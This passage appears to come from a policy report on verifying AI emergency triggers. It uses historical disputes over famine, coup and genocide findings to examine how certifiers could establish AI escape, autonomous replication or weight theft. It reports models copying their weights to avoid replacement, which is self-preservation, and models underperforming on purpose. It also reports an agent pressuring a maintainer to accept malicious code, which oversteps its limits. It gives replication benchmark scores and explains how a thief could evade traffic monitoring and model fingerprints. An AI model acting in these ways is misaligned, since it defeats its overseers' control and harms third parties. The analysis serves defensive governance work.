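Reagan had already made a more candid finding under another law. The Solarz Amendment required an aid cutoff if a country receiving aid, or its agents, illegally tried to export material from the United States for a nuclear weapon. Unlike the Pressler Amendment, it let the president waive the cutoff for reasons of national security. In January 1988, a month after the Pervez verdict, Reagan invoked the Solarz Amendment and waived the penalty. The option to waive the cutoff made it easier for him to acknowledge the smuggling,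 but using it meant that the finding did not affect the aid.

### Famine findings, which oblige nobody to act

If the mandated response were the only thing that provoked denial, nobody would bother to dispute a famine. The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a system that UN agencies, aid organizations and governments use to rank hunger emergencies, does not require anyone to respond to its findings. It also has the kind of numerical thresholds that drafters of an AI trigger might envy:

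- At least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food.
- At least 30% of children are acutely malnourished.
- At least two people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation, or from malnutrition combined with disease.

A famine classification needs clear evidence that an area has passed at least two of these thresholds, according to International IDEA's *Global hunger monitor declares state of famine in Gaza Governorate* (2025). When data suggest a famine, a committee of independent experts reviews the analysis before the IPC announces a result. Famine classifications have been rare. Al Jazeera's *What has led to a famine being confirmed in Gaza?* lists classifications before Gaza only in Somalia in 2011, South Sudan in 2017 and 2020, and Sudan in 2024.

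Governments have still fought these findings. In December 2024 Sudan's army-led government withdrew from the system the day before the IPC reported that famine had spread to five areas. It disputed both the facts and the IPC's authority, calling the IPC's reports unreliable and an affront to the country's sovereignty.

On August 22, 2025, the IPC Famine Review Committee (2025) published its finding of famine in Gaza Governorate, the area around Gaza City. Israel's foreign ministry replied that "There is no famine in Gaza" and that the finding rested on "Hamas lies laundered through organisations with vested interests" (L'Orient Today's *Israel rejects IPC report, says 'no famine in Gaza'* (2025)). FDD (2025), a think tank in Washington, cites an Israeli statement that food aid worth 4,400 calories per person per day had entered Gaza since August 1. But a large amount of food could cross the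 border while many households still went without, so this delivery figure could not settle whether Gaza had met the IPC's thresholds.

Israel also disputed the classification. Three weeks later, COGAT (the Israeli military body that coordinates aid to Gaza) and Israel's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) published a rebuttal accusing the IPC of misusing a 15% threshold for malnutrition. IPC guidance sets the threshold at 30% when surveyors compare children's weight with their height, and at 15% when they measure children's upper arms. Someone who had heard only of the 30% threshold could easily think the IPC had changed the standard to get the result it wanted. If the certifiers in the sample clause accepted two methods for identifying a model, they would need to publish both thresholds, and the reasons for any difference, before any case arose.

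### Who controls the evidence

Israel severely limits access to Gaza, which makes data hard to gather and confirm, according to CBS News. The IPC believed that conditions in North Gaza were at least as bad as in Gaza Governorate, but had too little data to classify the area. It had clear evidence on hunger and malnutrition in Gaza Governorate but incomplete records of deaths, so the experts had to rely partly on inference.

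Whatever its reasons, a government that restricts access can therefore prevent one finding and weaken another, then criticize the certifier for relying on thin evidence. Israel was fighting a war in Gaza, so the restrictions do not by themselves show that it meant to obstruct the IPC. A frontier developer would be in a similar position if it kept the institutes out of its data centers on grounds of commercial secrecy. An agreement could state in advance what the institutes may conclude when a party refuses access. North Gaza suggests that without such a term, the worst cases may go uncertified.

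The famine finding also had consequences outside the IPC's control. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that Israel, as the occupying power, had "unequivocal obligations" to ensure that food and medicine entered Gaza. The International Criminal Court had already issued arrest warrants in November 2024 for Israel's prime minister and its former defense minister, on charges that included using starvation as a method of warfare. An official finding of famine could affect such proceedings, Israel's reputation and its relations with allies.

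The prediction about severity therefore needs correcting, because a party's incentive to deny a finding depends on everything it expects to follow, including blame, lawsuits and pressure from voters. In outbreak reporting, for example, governments feared travel bans that WHO had not recommended. An AI developer might likewise resist a finding that its model had escaped, even if the only mandated response were a notice to other governments, because customers could leave and investors could sue.

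Blame also affects whether a party disputes a finding. In 2017 South Sudan's own statistics office helped to announce the country's famine, perhaps because the government had more to gain from aid than to lose from the finding. The sample clause suspends every party's training, but the finding names one developer's model, so that developer would bear blame that its competitors would not.

### Accepting the facts and rejecting the complainant

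The disputes over restoring UN sanctions on Iran were about who had the authority to restore them, so more accurate measurements of Iran's uranium would not have settled them. In August 2020 the United States tried to restore sanctions that the Security Council had lifted under the 2015 nuclear deal. International inspectors had reported that Iran was exceeding the deal's limits on enriched uranium, and Britain, France and Germany had also complained about it. But 13 of the Council's 15 members opposed the American move, mainly because the United States had left the deal in 2018 and so, in their view, could not use the deal's complaint procedure. When the three European governments used that procedure in 2025, Russia and China argued that they had lost the right to do so by breaking their own commitments.

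### Sincere doubt, alliances and selection

Officials sometimes avoid a finding because they honestly doubt it. That explanation is hard to believe for Rwanda, where the US government's own lawyers and analysts had little doubt, but it is more plausible for Bosnia. Christopher also avoided the plain word "genocide" for Bosnia until June 1994, when he told the Senate that genocide had occurred in both countries. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later convicted people of genocide for the 1995 Srebrenica massacre, but not for the atrocities of 1992 to 1994 that Christopher was describing. His wording followed political pressure more closely than the strength of the evidence.

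Alliance politics is a better rival explanation for Egypt and Pakistan. Jahangiri and Aziz (2013), in *U.S. Foreign Aid and Morsi's Ouster*, note that Egypt's aid was tied to its peace treaty with Israel and helped to fund American defense companies. Washington might have protected such a partner from any embarrassing finding, even if the penalty were mild. But Rwanda was not an important ally, and the United States applied the coup law in 2014 to Thailand, which is one, although much less aid was at stake there than in Egypt. Angering an ally is also one of the consequences of the response, so the two explanations overlap.

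The Afghan war alone does not explain the timing of Pakistan's certifications either. Soviet troops had left Afghanistan by February 1989, yet Bush certified Pakistan again that October. The United States was still backing the Afghan rebels, and Pakistan's nuclear program may have advanced over the following year, so both the stakes and the evidence could have changed before he stopped certifying in 1990.

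These cases are well known because people argued about them, so they cannot show how often severe responses lead to denial. The Congressional Research Service lists eight countries where the coup law has applied, including Mali, Burma and Niger, and seven cases in which the executive branch did not invoke it. The seven are only examples, so the comparison does not give a rate either, but it shows that governments sometimes make findings that carry heavy consequences. Together, these cases support the conclusion that such consequences give a certifier or an accused party a reason to resist a finding, and that clear evidence often fails to overcome that reason.

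### Smaller first steps and separate decisions

During the Pervez affair, Congressman James Leach argued that the Solarz Amendment put the administration "so much on the spot" that a waiver was virtually inevitable. He suggested intermediate sanctions, such as cutting part of the aid. An AI agreement could likewise respond to stronger evidence with stronger measures. Under a revised sample clause, a finding by one institute might require the developer to preserve its records and admit the other two institutes. If two institutes agreed, large training runs could then be paused for one day. The pause would continue for the remaining 13 days only if the institutes obtained further evidence, such as a copy of the weights from the outside server.

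In the earlier example, a party that stood to lose 20 from the full 14-day suspension would dispute the finding, because its break-even point was about 2.7. If the loss builds up evenly, the party loses only about 1.4 from a one-day pause and does better to accept it. This works only if the party believes the longer suspension is still undecided. If it expects the first day to lead automatically to the other 13, it will dispute the first finding as strongly as before. A one-day pause may also be too short to contain a model that is already spreading.

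Each level needs its own mandated response. "Acts of genocide" was in effect a lower level with no obligation attached, so officials could use it to acknowledge the killing without promising to act. The US government also used milder language during the 1999 Kosovo crisis, saying that "indicators of genocide" were present. It could say so quickly because it did not have to prove intent. NATO had already begun its air campaign, so the phrase was not a substitute for action. Buchwald and Keith recommend warnings of this kind, though they point out that advocates had less need to fight over the word in Kosovo because the US response was strong.

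Drafters can also give the finding and the response to different bodies. The UN's special adviser on genocide prevention may collect information and issue warnings, but the mandate rules out deciding whether genocide has occurred. The IPC's experts, by contrast, make the finding and leave the response to others. Israel's objections did not stop them from publishing, whereas the US government never ruled on Egypt. Separating the two roles can therefore put a finding on the record, where third parties can examine it, even if the accused party still denies it.

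A deadline would prevent the kind of silence that followed Egypt's coup. The institutes could be required to answer "yes", "no" or "not enough evidence" within a fixed number of days, and to explain their answer rather than repeat the wording of the rule, as the Pakistan certifications did. A limited waiver could then let a council shorten the suspension without changing the finding. Congress added such a waiver to the coup law in fiscal year 2023. It covers only one program at a time, and the secretary of state must certify to Congress that the waiver serves national security. The State Department first used it in 2024 to give Gabon maritime security assistance while the coup finding remained in force.

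## Measuring autonomous replication and escape

Certifiers of coups and famines can look back at earlier cases. Certifiers of an AI escape have no such record, so drafters have to work out from tests what an escape would look like and what evidence it would leave. Discussions of AI replication often mix up three claims:

- A model can replicate itself in a test.
- A model has tried to replicate itself without instructions to do so.
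- A copy of a model is running outside its developer's control.

Only a copy running outside its developer's control would meet the sample clause, but most published evidence concerns what models can do in tests. There is also some evidence that models attempt to replicate. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2025) in which more than half of the models did so under operational pressure. It also cites Meinke and colleagues (2024), who found that frontier models sometimes tried to copy their weights to outside servers after encountering information that they would be replaced.

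There is much less evidence of escaped copies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) reviews incidents from the summer of 2026 in which agents reached external computer systems, but it does not report that any model copied itself there. This is only mildly reassuring, because Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with AI's capabilities.

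### Four steps and the records they leave

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, divides replication into four steps. A model must obtain its own weights, obtain compute, get a copy running on that compute, and keep it running despite attempts to shut it down. Each step would leave different records.

| Step | Record that would show it | Who holds the record | How the developer might reply |
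|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | A log of a very large transfer from the developer's servers | The developer | "That was a backup." |
| Obtaining compute | A rental account, identity check and payment | The cloud and payment companies | "A person opened the account." |
| Running a copy | Weight files on the server, and answers that match the original model's | The server's owner and anyone with access to the copy | "It's an imitation, or we put it there." |
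| Persisting | The copy's return after the host shut it down | The host, and the institutes if they watched | "A person restarted it." |

The evidence becomes more public as replication proceeds. At the start, a neutral government would have to trust the developer's logs. Once a copy is running, the government's own scientists can send it questions and compare the answers with the original's. For this comparison, developers would have to give the institutes reference answers or a digital fingerprint of each model in advance.

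Most replies in the table concern who was responsible rather than what happened. A rental account shows that someone obtained compute, but a person and an AI agent might leave identical records. The sample clause avoids this argument because it does not depend on who moved the model.

### Replication tests and their scores

AISI's test, RepliBench, covers 20 kinds of task, such as passing identity checks for financial services and buying compute from a cloud company. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The leading models did best at obtaining money and compute, and worse at getting a copy running and keeping access to the computer.

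RepliBench scores each task separately, but a real escape would require a model to complete all the steps in sequence without anyone noticing. If a model had an independent 60% chance of completing each of the four steps, it would complete all four only about 13% of the time.

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested a longer sequence of steps in one attempt. They told each model to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and install a working copy of a model there. A run counted as a success only if the new copy answered requests. Certifiers could use the same criterion, since weights stored on a disk are not a running model.

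| Model | Success rate, excluding refusals | Success rate, all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% | 27% |

The success rate of Anthropic's models rose from 6% with Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% with Opus 4.6, released nine months later. Stronger models have appeared since. The Qwen models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them.

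Air and colleagues report rates that exclude refusals, but their counts also give the rates for all runs. Two honest people could therefore easily disagree about a score. OpenAI could say that GPT-5.4 replicated a model in 15% of all runs, while a rival could exclude refusals and say 33%. The rate without refusals better measures what an open-weight model can do, since AISI notes that users can cheaply remove a model's trained tendency to refuse. But an agreement that used such scores would need to specify whether refusals count as runs.

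The Claude and GPT models also copied Qwen's weights, because they had no access to their own. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as deploying "a complete, functional replica of itself", so under that definition even the 81% score did not measure self-replication. The Qwen models did copy themselves. In one run, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a server in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, after a single initial instruction. Each target had one planted weakness and no other defenses, so the run does not show how quickly a model could spread across well-protected computers.

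Anthropic tested whether models could spread without a data center. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) concluded that small models might be months away from replicating on devices such as TV boxes and smart ovens. In their main test, a model had to spread across eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

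The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) lists two limits that the researchers stated. The devices had an opening that required no login, and the model directing the copying ran on a separate server because the devices were too small for it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that Gregory Kurtzer, who heads the software company CIQ, called the experiment "engineered to succeed" and said it still failed to demonstrate self-replication. Kurtzer did not challenge the four successes in five trials. The dispute was about how to classify the result, and it arose over a published experiment that did not oblige anyone to act.

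More realistic tests would reduce such objections, but there are limits to how realistic researchers can make them. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025 and called the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies they assessed on it pointed in opposite directions. The 2026 tests are stronger evidence that models can replicate autonomously. But Uuk and colleagues suggest that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous behaviors under realistic conditions. A fully realistic replication test would release a model onto computers whose owners had not agreed to it, which could itself cause the emergency.

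### What a test score can trigger

A high score is a good reason to take precautions. An agreement could require the developer of a high-scoring model to strengthen the security of its weights, restrict the model's internet access and register every server where a copy is allowed to run. These measures would disrupt the developer's work much less than suspending training, so the developer would have less reason to dispute the score.

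A test score cannot prove that there is an emergency, because a model that succeeds in 81% of test runs may never have left its developer's servers. AISI notes that even a model with a perfect score on RepliBench might be unable to replicate outside the test, or might not try.

A low score doesn't prove that a model is safe either. Models can deliberately underperform when researchers tell them to, although AISI had not detected any intentional underperformance in its own test runs. A developer that wants to avoid the precautions could also test its model halfheartedly.

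Some evaluators have argued that a model is too weak to replicate because it cannot complete long tasks. METR, an independent evaluator, relied mainly on this argument for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which had an even chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours and 40 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the equivalent task length was 12 hours, according to miclchen's blog post *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*. The argument gets harder to make with each new generation of models.

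Developers have also been free to change their own thresholds. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's safety policy once made autonomous replication a trigger for stricter safeguards. The 2024 version reduced it to a "checkpoint" that did not require those safeguards, and the 2026 version removed it from the thresholds for them. OpenAI moved replication to a research category that no longer affects releases. The companies may have had good reasons for these changes, but a party that can change a threshold alone can avoid the trigger without disputing whether its model has met it.

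### One event under five definitions

Certifiers could avoid some of these problems by ruling on "loss of control" instead of replication, but their ruling would depend on how the term was defined, as with the disabled shutdown script earlier. AISI reported a real case in August 2026. During its cybersecurity tests, an AI agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and pressured the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of harm. The testers had allowed internet access and switched off some safety filters, but nobody had authorized what the agent did.

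| Source | What it looks for | Does the incident count? |
|---|---|---|
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Warning signs of loss of control, on a scale from 0 to 5 | Yes, at level 2 |
| Uuk and colleagues | Developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behavior | Arguably |
| Somani and colleagues | Human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences | Probably not |
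| *The Loss of Control Playbook* | Three degrees, based on how severe the harm is and how hard it is to stop | At most as "deviation", the mildest |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as quoted by Gruetzemacher | Systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible | No |

The level 2 rating comes from the Institute for Security and Technology, which applied its own scale to this incident and others from that summer. The other answers follow from the wording of the definitions.

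The definitions would also trigger a response at different times. The *Playbook*, from the safety organization Apollo Research, defines two degrees of loss of control more severe than deviation. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but not impossible to contain, while "strict" loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction. A trigger set at the strict level would be useless because nobody would be left to respond, and one set at the bounded level would take effect only after much of the damage had been done. Level 2 on the institute's scale would trigger a response earlier, but it covers incidents too minor to justify stopping everyone's training.

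### Why location is easier to prove than intent

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues look for seven warning signs, which they call "indicators": scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behavior, unauthorized acquisition of resources, gradual drift in a model's behavior, and "goal misgeneralization", which means competently pursuing an unintended goal. They call a documented case of any of these an "indication". Identifying several of the indicators requires judging what the system was trying to do.

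The Institute for Security and Technology found goal misgeneralization in the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents, but it also judged that the agents were focused on completing their task rather than pursuing any broader goal. OpenAI could therefore reply that the agents were pursuing the goal it had set and that only their methods were unauthorized.

In an incident at Anthropic, the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. An objector could blame the model, the instructions or the people who set up the test. The institute asked what the instructions in these incidents said, because the wording would help separate the model's behavior from human mistakes. However, the developers and their testing partners hold those records.

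Even researchers with full records disagree about intent. Uuk and colleagues found that experiments on deception provided the broadest evidence in their review, but they still could not tell whether the models were deceiving people in pursuit of a goal or repeating patterns from their training. A certifier would have to settle that question within days, while a party to the dispute was determined to prove the certifier wrong.

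The condition "runs on hardware its developer does not control" is much easier to check. The institutes have to identify the model, find out who owns the machine and decide whether the developer controls it. To avoid arguments about rental contracts, drafters could define control as the ability to stop the copy on request. The institutes would ask the developer to shut the copy down within an hour and check whether it stopped. A developer running an authorized test could easily comply, but one whose model had escaped probably could not.

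This would show only that the developer controlled the copy the institutes had found, since other copies might be running elsewhere. A location test would also have missed the agent in AISI's tests, which put pressure on a stranger without moving its weights.

### False alarms under the sample clause

The sample clause would produce several kinds of false alarm. The most common would come from frontier models with published weights. Anyone could run these at any time, so training would have to stop almost permanently. Drafters could exclude published models, but the small replicators that Zhou and Freeman warn about would be built on those models. These replicators would need a separate trigger, and suspending large training runs would do little to stop them.

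Authorized tests would also cause false alarms. Air and colleagues put working copies of Qwen3.6-27B on rented servers from three cloud companies. If a developer ran a similar test with an unpublished model, the register of tests described earlier and the one-hour shutdown request would usually show that nothing had escaped.

Criminals or spies could also be running a stolen copy that does whatever they ask. That would be a false alarm about autonomous replication, but the finding would still be true and the danger real. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worry more about criminals using AI agents than about AI acting alone. Under the International AI Safety Report's definition, the theft would not count as loss of control, since the thieves would control the model.

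The clause could also miss real cases on a technicality. Zhou and Freeman ran one model across 15 TV boxes, none of which had enough memory to hold all of it. A developer could argue that no single piece of hardware was "running" the model. Counting any group of machines that together answer requests as running the model would close this gap.

A narrower version of the clause might read:

> If two of three certifying institutes find a model with unpublished weights answering requests on unregistered hardware, and its developer cannot shut it down within an hour of the institutes asking, all parties suspend new large training runs for 14 days.

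Each condition refers to something an outsider could observe or look up. But the institutes would still have to find the copy first, and any delay could give it time to replicate. Zhou and Freeman estimate that replicators on small devices would take days to double in number. If they doubled every three days, one copy would become about 25 during a two-week dispute.

Like the original, the narrower clause does not distinguish an escaped model from a stolen one, but responders need to know which it is. Police can look for a thief who is running a stolen copy, whereas a model that copied itself may do so again from the developer's servers.

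## Proving that model weights were stolen

The sample clause applies to a stolen model only after someone finds a copy running. A trigger could instead apply to the theft itself, perhaps weeks earlier. The certifier would then have to establish up to four things:

1. Data left the developer's systems.
2. The data included the model's weights.
3. The thief can use the copy.
4. A particular person, company or state took it.

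A data breach, the theft of weights, the theft of a usable copy, and the thief's identity each need separate proof. An intruder may copy thousands of files without reaching the weights, or may take encrypted weights without the key. A developer may also be certain that a usable copy was stolen and have no idea who has it.

The thief's identity is often the hardest point to prove. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) plans for attackers comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Such attackers could route the theft through other people's computers and imitate another group's methods. But a trigger does not have to require proof of who the thief is. The sample clause does not, and a theft trigger could also require proof only up to the third point.

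### Access logs and outbound traffic

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A log showing that an account opened the weight files | Someone could have copied the weights | Whether the account had permission, and whether anything left |
| A record of a large outbound transfer | Data left | What the data was |
| A suspect model that answers like the original | The two models are related | Whether anyone copied weights |
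| A suspect model with closely matching weights | One model derives from the other, or both from a third | How the holder got the weights |
| A recovered file identical to the original | The file is the developer's model | Who put it there |

The developer holds the first two kinds of evidence, and neither is conclusive. A stolen model is harder to spot in a traffic record if the thief transfers it slowly. A model with 500 billion weights, stored in two bytes each, fills 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Transferring it takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours, at 1 gigabit per second, and about nine days at 10 megabits per second. The thief could also quantize the model by rounding each weight to four bits. This lowers the model's quality somewhat, but cuts the file to a quarter of its size and the slow transfer to a little over two days.

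Suppose the developer sends text to a million users at once, at 200 bytes per second each. Its normal outbound traffic is then 1.6 gigabits per second. The fast theft would increase that by more than 60%, which monitoring staff should notice. The slow one would add 0.6%, which they could easily mistake for daily variation.

Thiergart and colleagues would therefore keep the most sensitive models in isolated "Weight Enclaves", where hardware limits how fast data can leave. They do not set one limit for everyone, but at 250 kilobits per second, for example, 1 terabyte of weights would take about a year to transfer out, and a quantized copy about three months.

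A hardware limit would also help a certifier test accusations. If a developer claimed to have lost the whole terabyte over the network in one night, the institutes could reply that only about 1 or 2 gigabytes could have left. But the limit is practical only for models whose legitimate output is small, such as those a developer uses internally for research. It also would not stop an employee from walking out with a drive, so clean traffic records cannot prove that nothing was stolen.

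### Matching a suspect model to the original

If investigators recover a file, they can check whether it is an exact copy of a model's weights by using a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from the file's contents. Two different files practically never produce the same hash, and nobody can reconstruct the weights from it. A developer could deposit the hash of each new model with the three institutes, which would compare it with the hash of any recovered file. But a thief can defeat this test by changing a single weight, and quantization changes nearly all of them.

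Model fingerprints are designed to survive such changes. *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) calculates one from the attention weights, which govern how a model relates the words in a text to one another. These weights form matrices, or grids of numbers. The method extracts their singular values and eigenvalues, which describe how a matrix stretches whatever it multiplies. Reordering a matrix's rows to disguise a stolen model does not change the singular values. Zhang and colleagues report that the fingerprint also held up well against quantization, pruning (deleting less important weights) and further training.

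This method requires the suspect model's weights, which in practice limits it to models whose weights are already available, as *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) notes. "Black-box" methods need only the suspect model's answers. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) describes one that uses specially designed prompts to make a model choose between pairs of tokens (words or parts of words). Models derived from the same original tend to make the same choices. In tests on five original models and about 700 suspects, the method detected most derived models and produced almost no false positives.

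Even a very low false-alarm rate may produce too many false matches in a large search. If all 700 suspects had been unrelated to the originals and the method had cleared every one, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.4%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a search of 10,000 unrelated models would produce about 40 false matches. Institutes could use black-box tests to find suspects, but they would need the weights to confirm a match.

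A failed match does not clear the suspect either, because a thief would have a strong reason to try to erase the fingerprint. *EverTracer* (2025), which detects fingerprint data that the owner has trained the model to memorize, acknowledges that researchers have not systematically studied attacks designed to erase such data.

A neutral body could compare two models without publishing either:

1. Each developer deposits a hash of its weights when it finishes training a model.
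2. After an accusation, both parties load their weights onto an offline computer that the institutes control. The institutes check the accuser's file against its deposited hash.
3. The institutes put the same questions to the suspect's file and to its public service, in case the suspect has handed over a different model.
4. A program that both parties have inspected compares the weights and prints only a similarity score, beside scores for models known to be related and unrelated.
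5. The institutes erase the computer.

The institutes would need to set the method and the passing score before any accusation. Zhang and colleagues warn that some earlier methods are open to "false claim attacks", in which an accuser falsely claims to own someone else's model. Developers might also refuse to take part because the offline computer would be an attractive target for thieves.

The third step fails if the suspect runs the model only in secret, which may be the usual case. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a state such as Russia would make no money from selling public access to a stolen model, because it lacks the computing infrastructure to compete with OpenAI on price. The institutes could not query a secret model until an informant or a raid led them to the server.

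People can dispute a match between two models even when both are public. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) measured the spread of values in each weight matrix and concluded that Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE may have been derived from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B. Huawei denied it. Anyone could repeat the measurement, so the dispute was about what the similarity meant. Alibaba had published Qwen's weights, so a proven match could have shown false statements or a breach of license, but not the theft of secret weights.

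### Why distillation confuses the category

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic called distillation itself a "widely used and legitimate training method", which developers use to make smaller versions of their own models. It objected that competitors had broken its terms of service and regional restrictions.

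If each of the 16 million answers contained 8 kilobytes of text, they would total about 128 gigabytes, half the size of the quantized model in the earlier example. Anthropic's own service would have sent all of it as ordinary replies. Traffic volume alone is therefore not enough to distinguish distillation from weight theft or from normal business.

The US government took up the complaint in an April White House memo, reported in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In July, American officials accused Moonshot of IP theft over its model Kimi K3. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* that researchers saw a lack of evidence for the claim.

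On September 8 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a more detailed accusation. They named six Chinese companies and listed the American models each had targeted, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. They also said the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", Chan (2026) reported in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*.

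China disputed both the facts and the classification. Its foreign ministry told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears". Its commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies use too, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Three weeks later OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

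These accusations concern outputs, but people often describe distillation as theft. Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, attributing part of China's rapid progress to "theft via distillation". OECD's *US Accuses Chinese AI Firms of Systematic Theft of AI Models* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, also uses the word. If an agreement had defined its trigger only as "theft of a frontier model", the United States could have argued in September that the trigger had been met, and China would have had a respectable argument that it had not.

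Drafters can avoid this by limiting the trigger to copied weight files. Comparing weights should usually distinguish copying from distillation, because a developer can distill a model into weights that it trained separately. Black-box tests are riskier because a distilled model may have learned to answer like the original.

The narrower wording covers fewer cases, because a rival might gain much of a model's ability through distillation or leaked know-how without meeting the trigger. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that some valuable techniques can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen, and that they generally cannot be isolated as a single digital artifact. Weights can be isolated this way, so their theft is easier to define and check.

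### What is on record

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a spy or criminal stealing an unpublished frontier model's weights. Several known incidents come close:

- In 2023 a hacker reportedly entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained information about its technology.
- In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies.
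- In April 2026 an unauthorized group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The reports describe access to the model, which does not require a copy of its weights.
- In September 2026 the French developer Mistral denied a new breach after someone offered its code for sale. The code closely resembled material leaked in May, according to Amir (2026), in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach*.

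The Mistral case suggests that even a perfect match between a recovered file and the original weights can show what someone took but not when. A thief could therefore present a new theft as an old one.

Weights have also leaked from people who had permission to hold them. In 2023 someone posted Meta's first Llama model online about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model that resembled Mistral's, and Mistral's chief executive soon acknowledged that a customer's employee had leaked a quantized version of an older model. The admission did Mistral little harm and obliged nobody to act, so it is weak evidence of how a developer would behave if admitting a leak could set off an emergency trigger.

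The lack of confirmed thefts is only mildly reassuring, given the state of developers' security. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, RAND, 2024) defines five security levels. A system at SL3 can probably stop criminal syndicates and insiders. At SL4 it can probably stop most standard operations by the leading state-level attackers, and at SL5 it could plausibly stop most of their top-priority operations. The study identified 38 distinct ways to attack, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a company whose chief executive co-wrote the study.

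In mid-2026 *Closing the AI Security Gap* put frontier developers at roughly SL3. It credited Anthropic with one SL4 measure, allowing only approved programs to run, and with progress towards another. SL4 requires hardware limits on outbound bandwidth, and Anthropic so far limits it only through its network. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were between SL2 and SL3 and noted that none of this is publicly stated. The task force behind the SL5 draft wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Until then, a capable state might steal a model without leaving a record that anyone notices.

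### Concealment and false accusations

Weight theft is one of the clearest events a trigger could use, because it either happened or did not, and investigators can test a recovered copy precisely. But the victim usually learns of the theft first and, like the developer of an escaped model, has commercial and legal reasons to stay silent. It would have another reason if the agreement suspended its training after a theft. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the law does not always require developers to disclose such incidents.

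The thief will deny the theft, and a state can back up its denial by refusing inspectors. An accuser may also be lying. A government could use an accusation to justify trade restrictions, and a developer that had fallen behind could invent a theft to stop its competitors' training. The developer could plant its own weights on a rival's server, and the file's hash would match the original's. The institutes would need evidence of how the file got there, such as the hosting company's records from before the accusation.

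A trigger based on the victim's logs can fire within hours, but it relies on evidence from a party with a stake in the answer. Requiring a recovered copy of the weights makes the trigger much harder to dispute, but the copy may turn up months late or never. Drafters could use the logs to trigger a mild first step and reserve any severe measures until a copy is recovered.

### Responding to a theft that nobody can reverse

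The 14-day suspension in the sample clause is poorly suited to theft. It would not retrieve the weights, and a thief outside the agreement could use the two weeks to catch up. The best argument for it is that other developers might be vulnerable to the same attack and could use the time to check their systems, but they could do this without stopping their training if the victim told them how the thief got in.

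The first step could instead be a confidential warning to the other parties, while the victim changes its encryption keys and cuts off suspect accounts. Cloud companies could look for the stolen model on their servers, and software companies could quickly fix weaknesses that the model might exploit. The victim could also be required to stop training more capable models until inspectors confirm that it has closed the gap, because a thief who still has access could take the next model.

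That last measure addresses the danger directly, but it gives the victim another reason to hide the theft. An agreement could let a developer that reports a theft within a day continue training under inspection, and fully suspend training at one that conceals it. This would encourage reporting only if developers that concealed a theft faced a real risk of being exposed, for example by employees with legal protection for speaking out.

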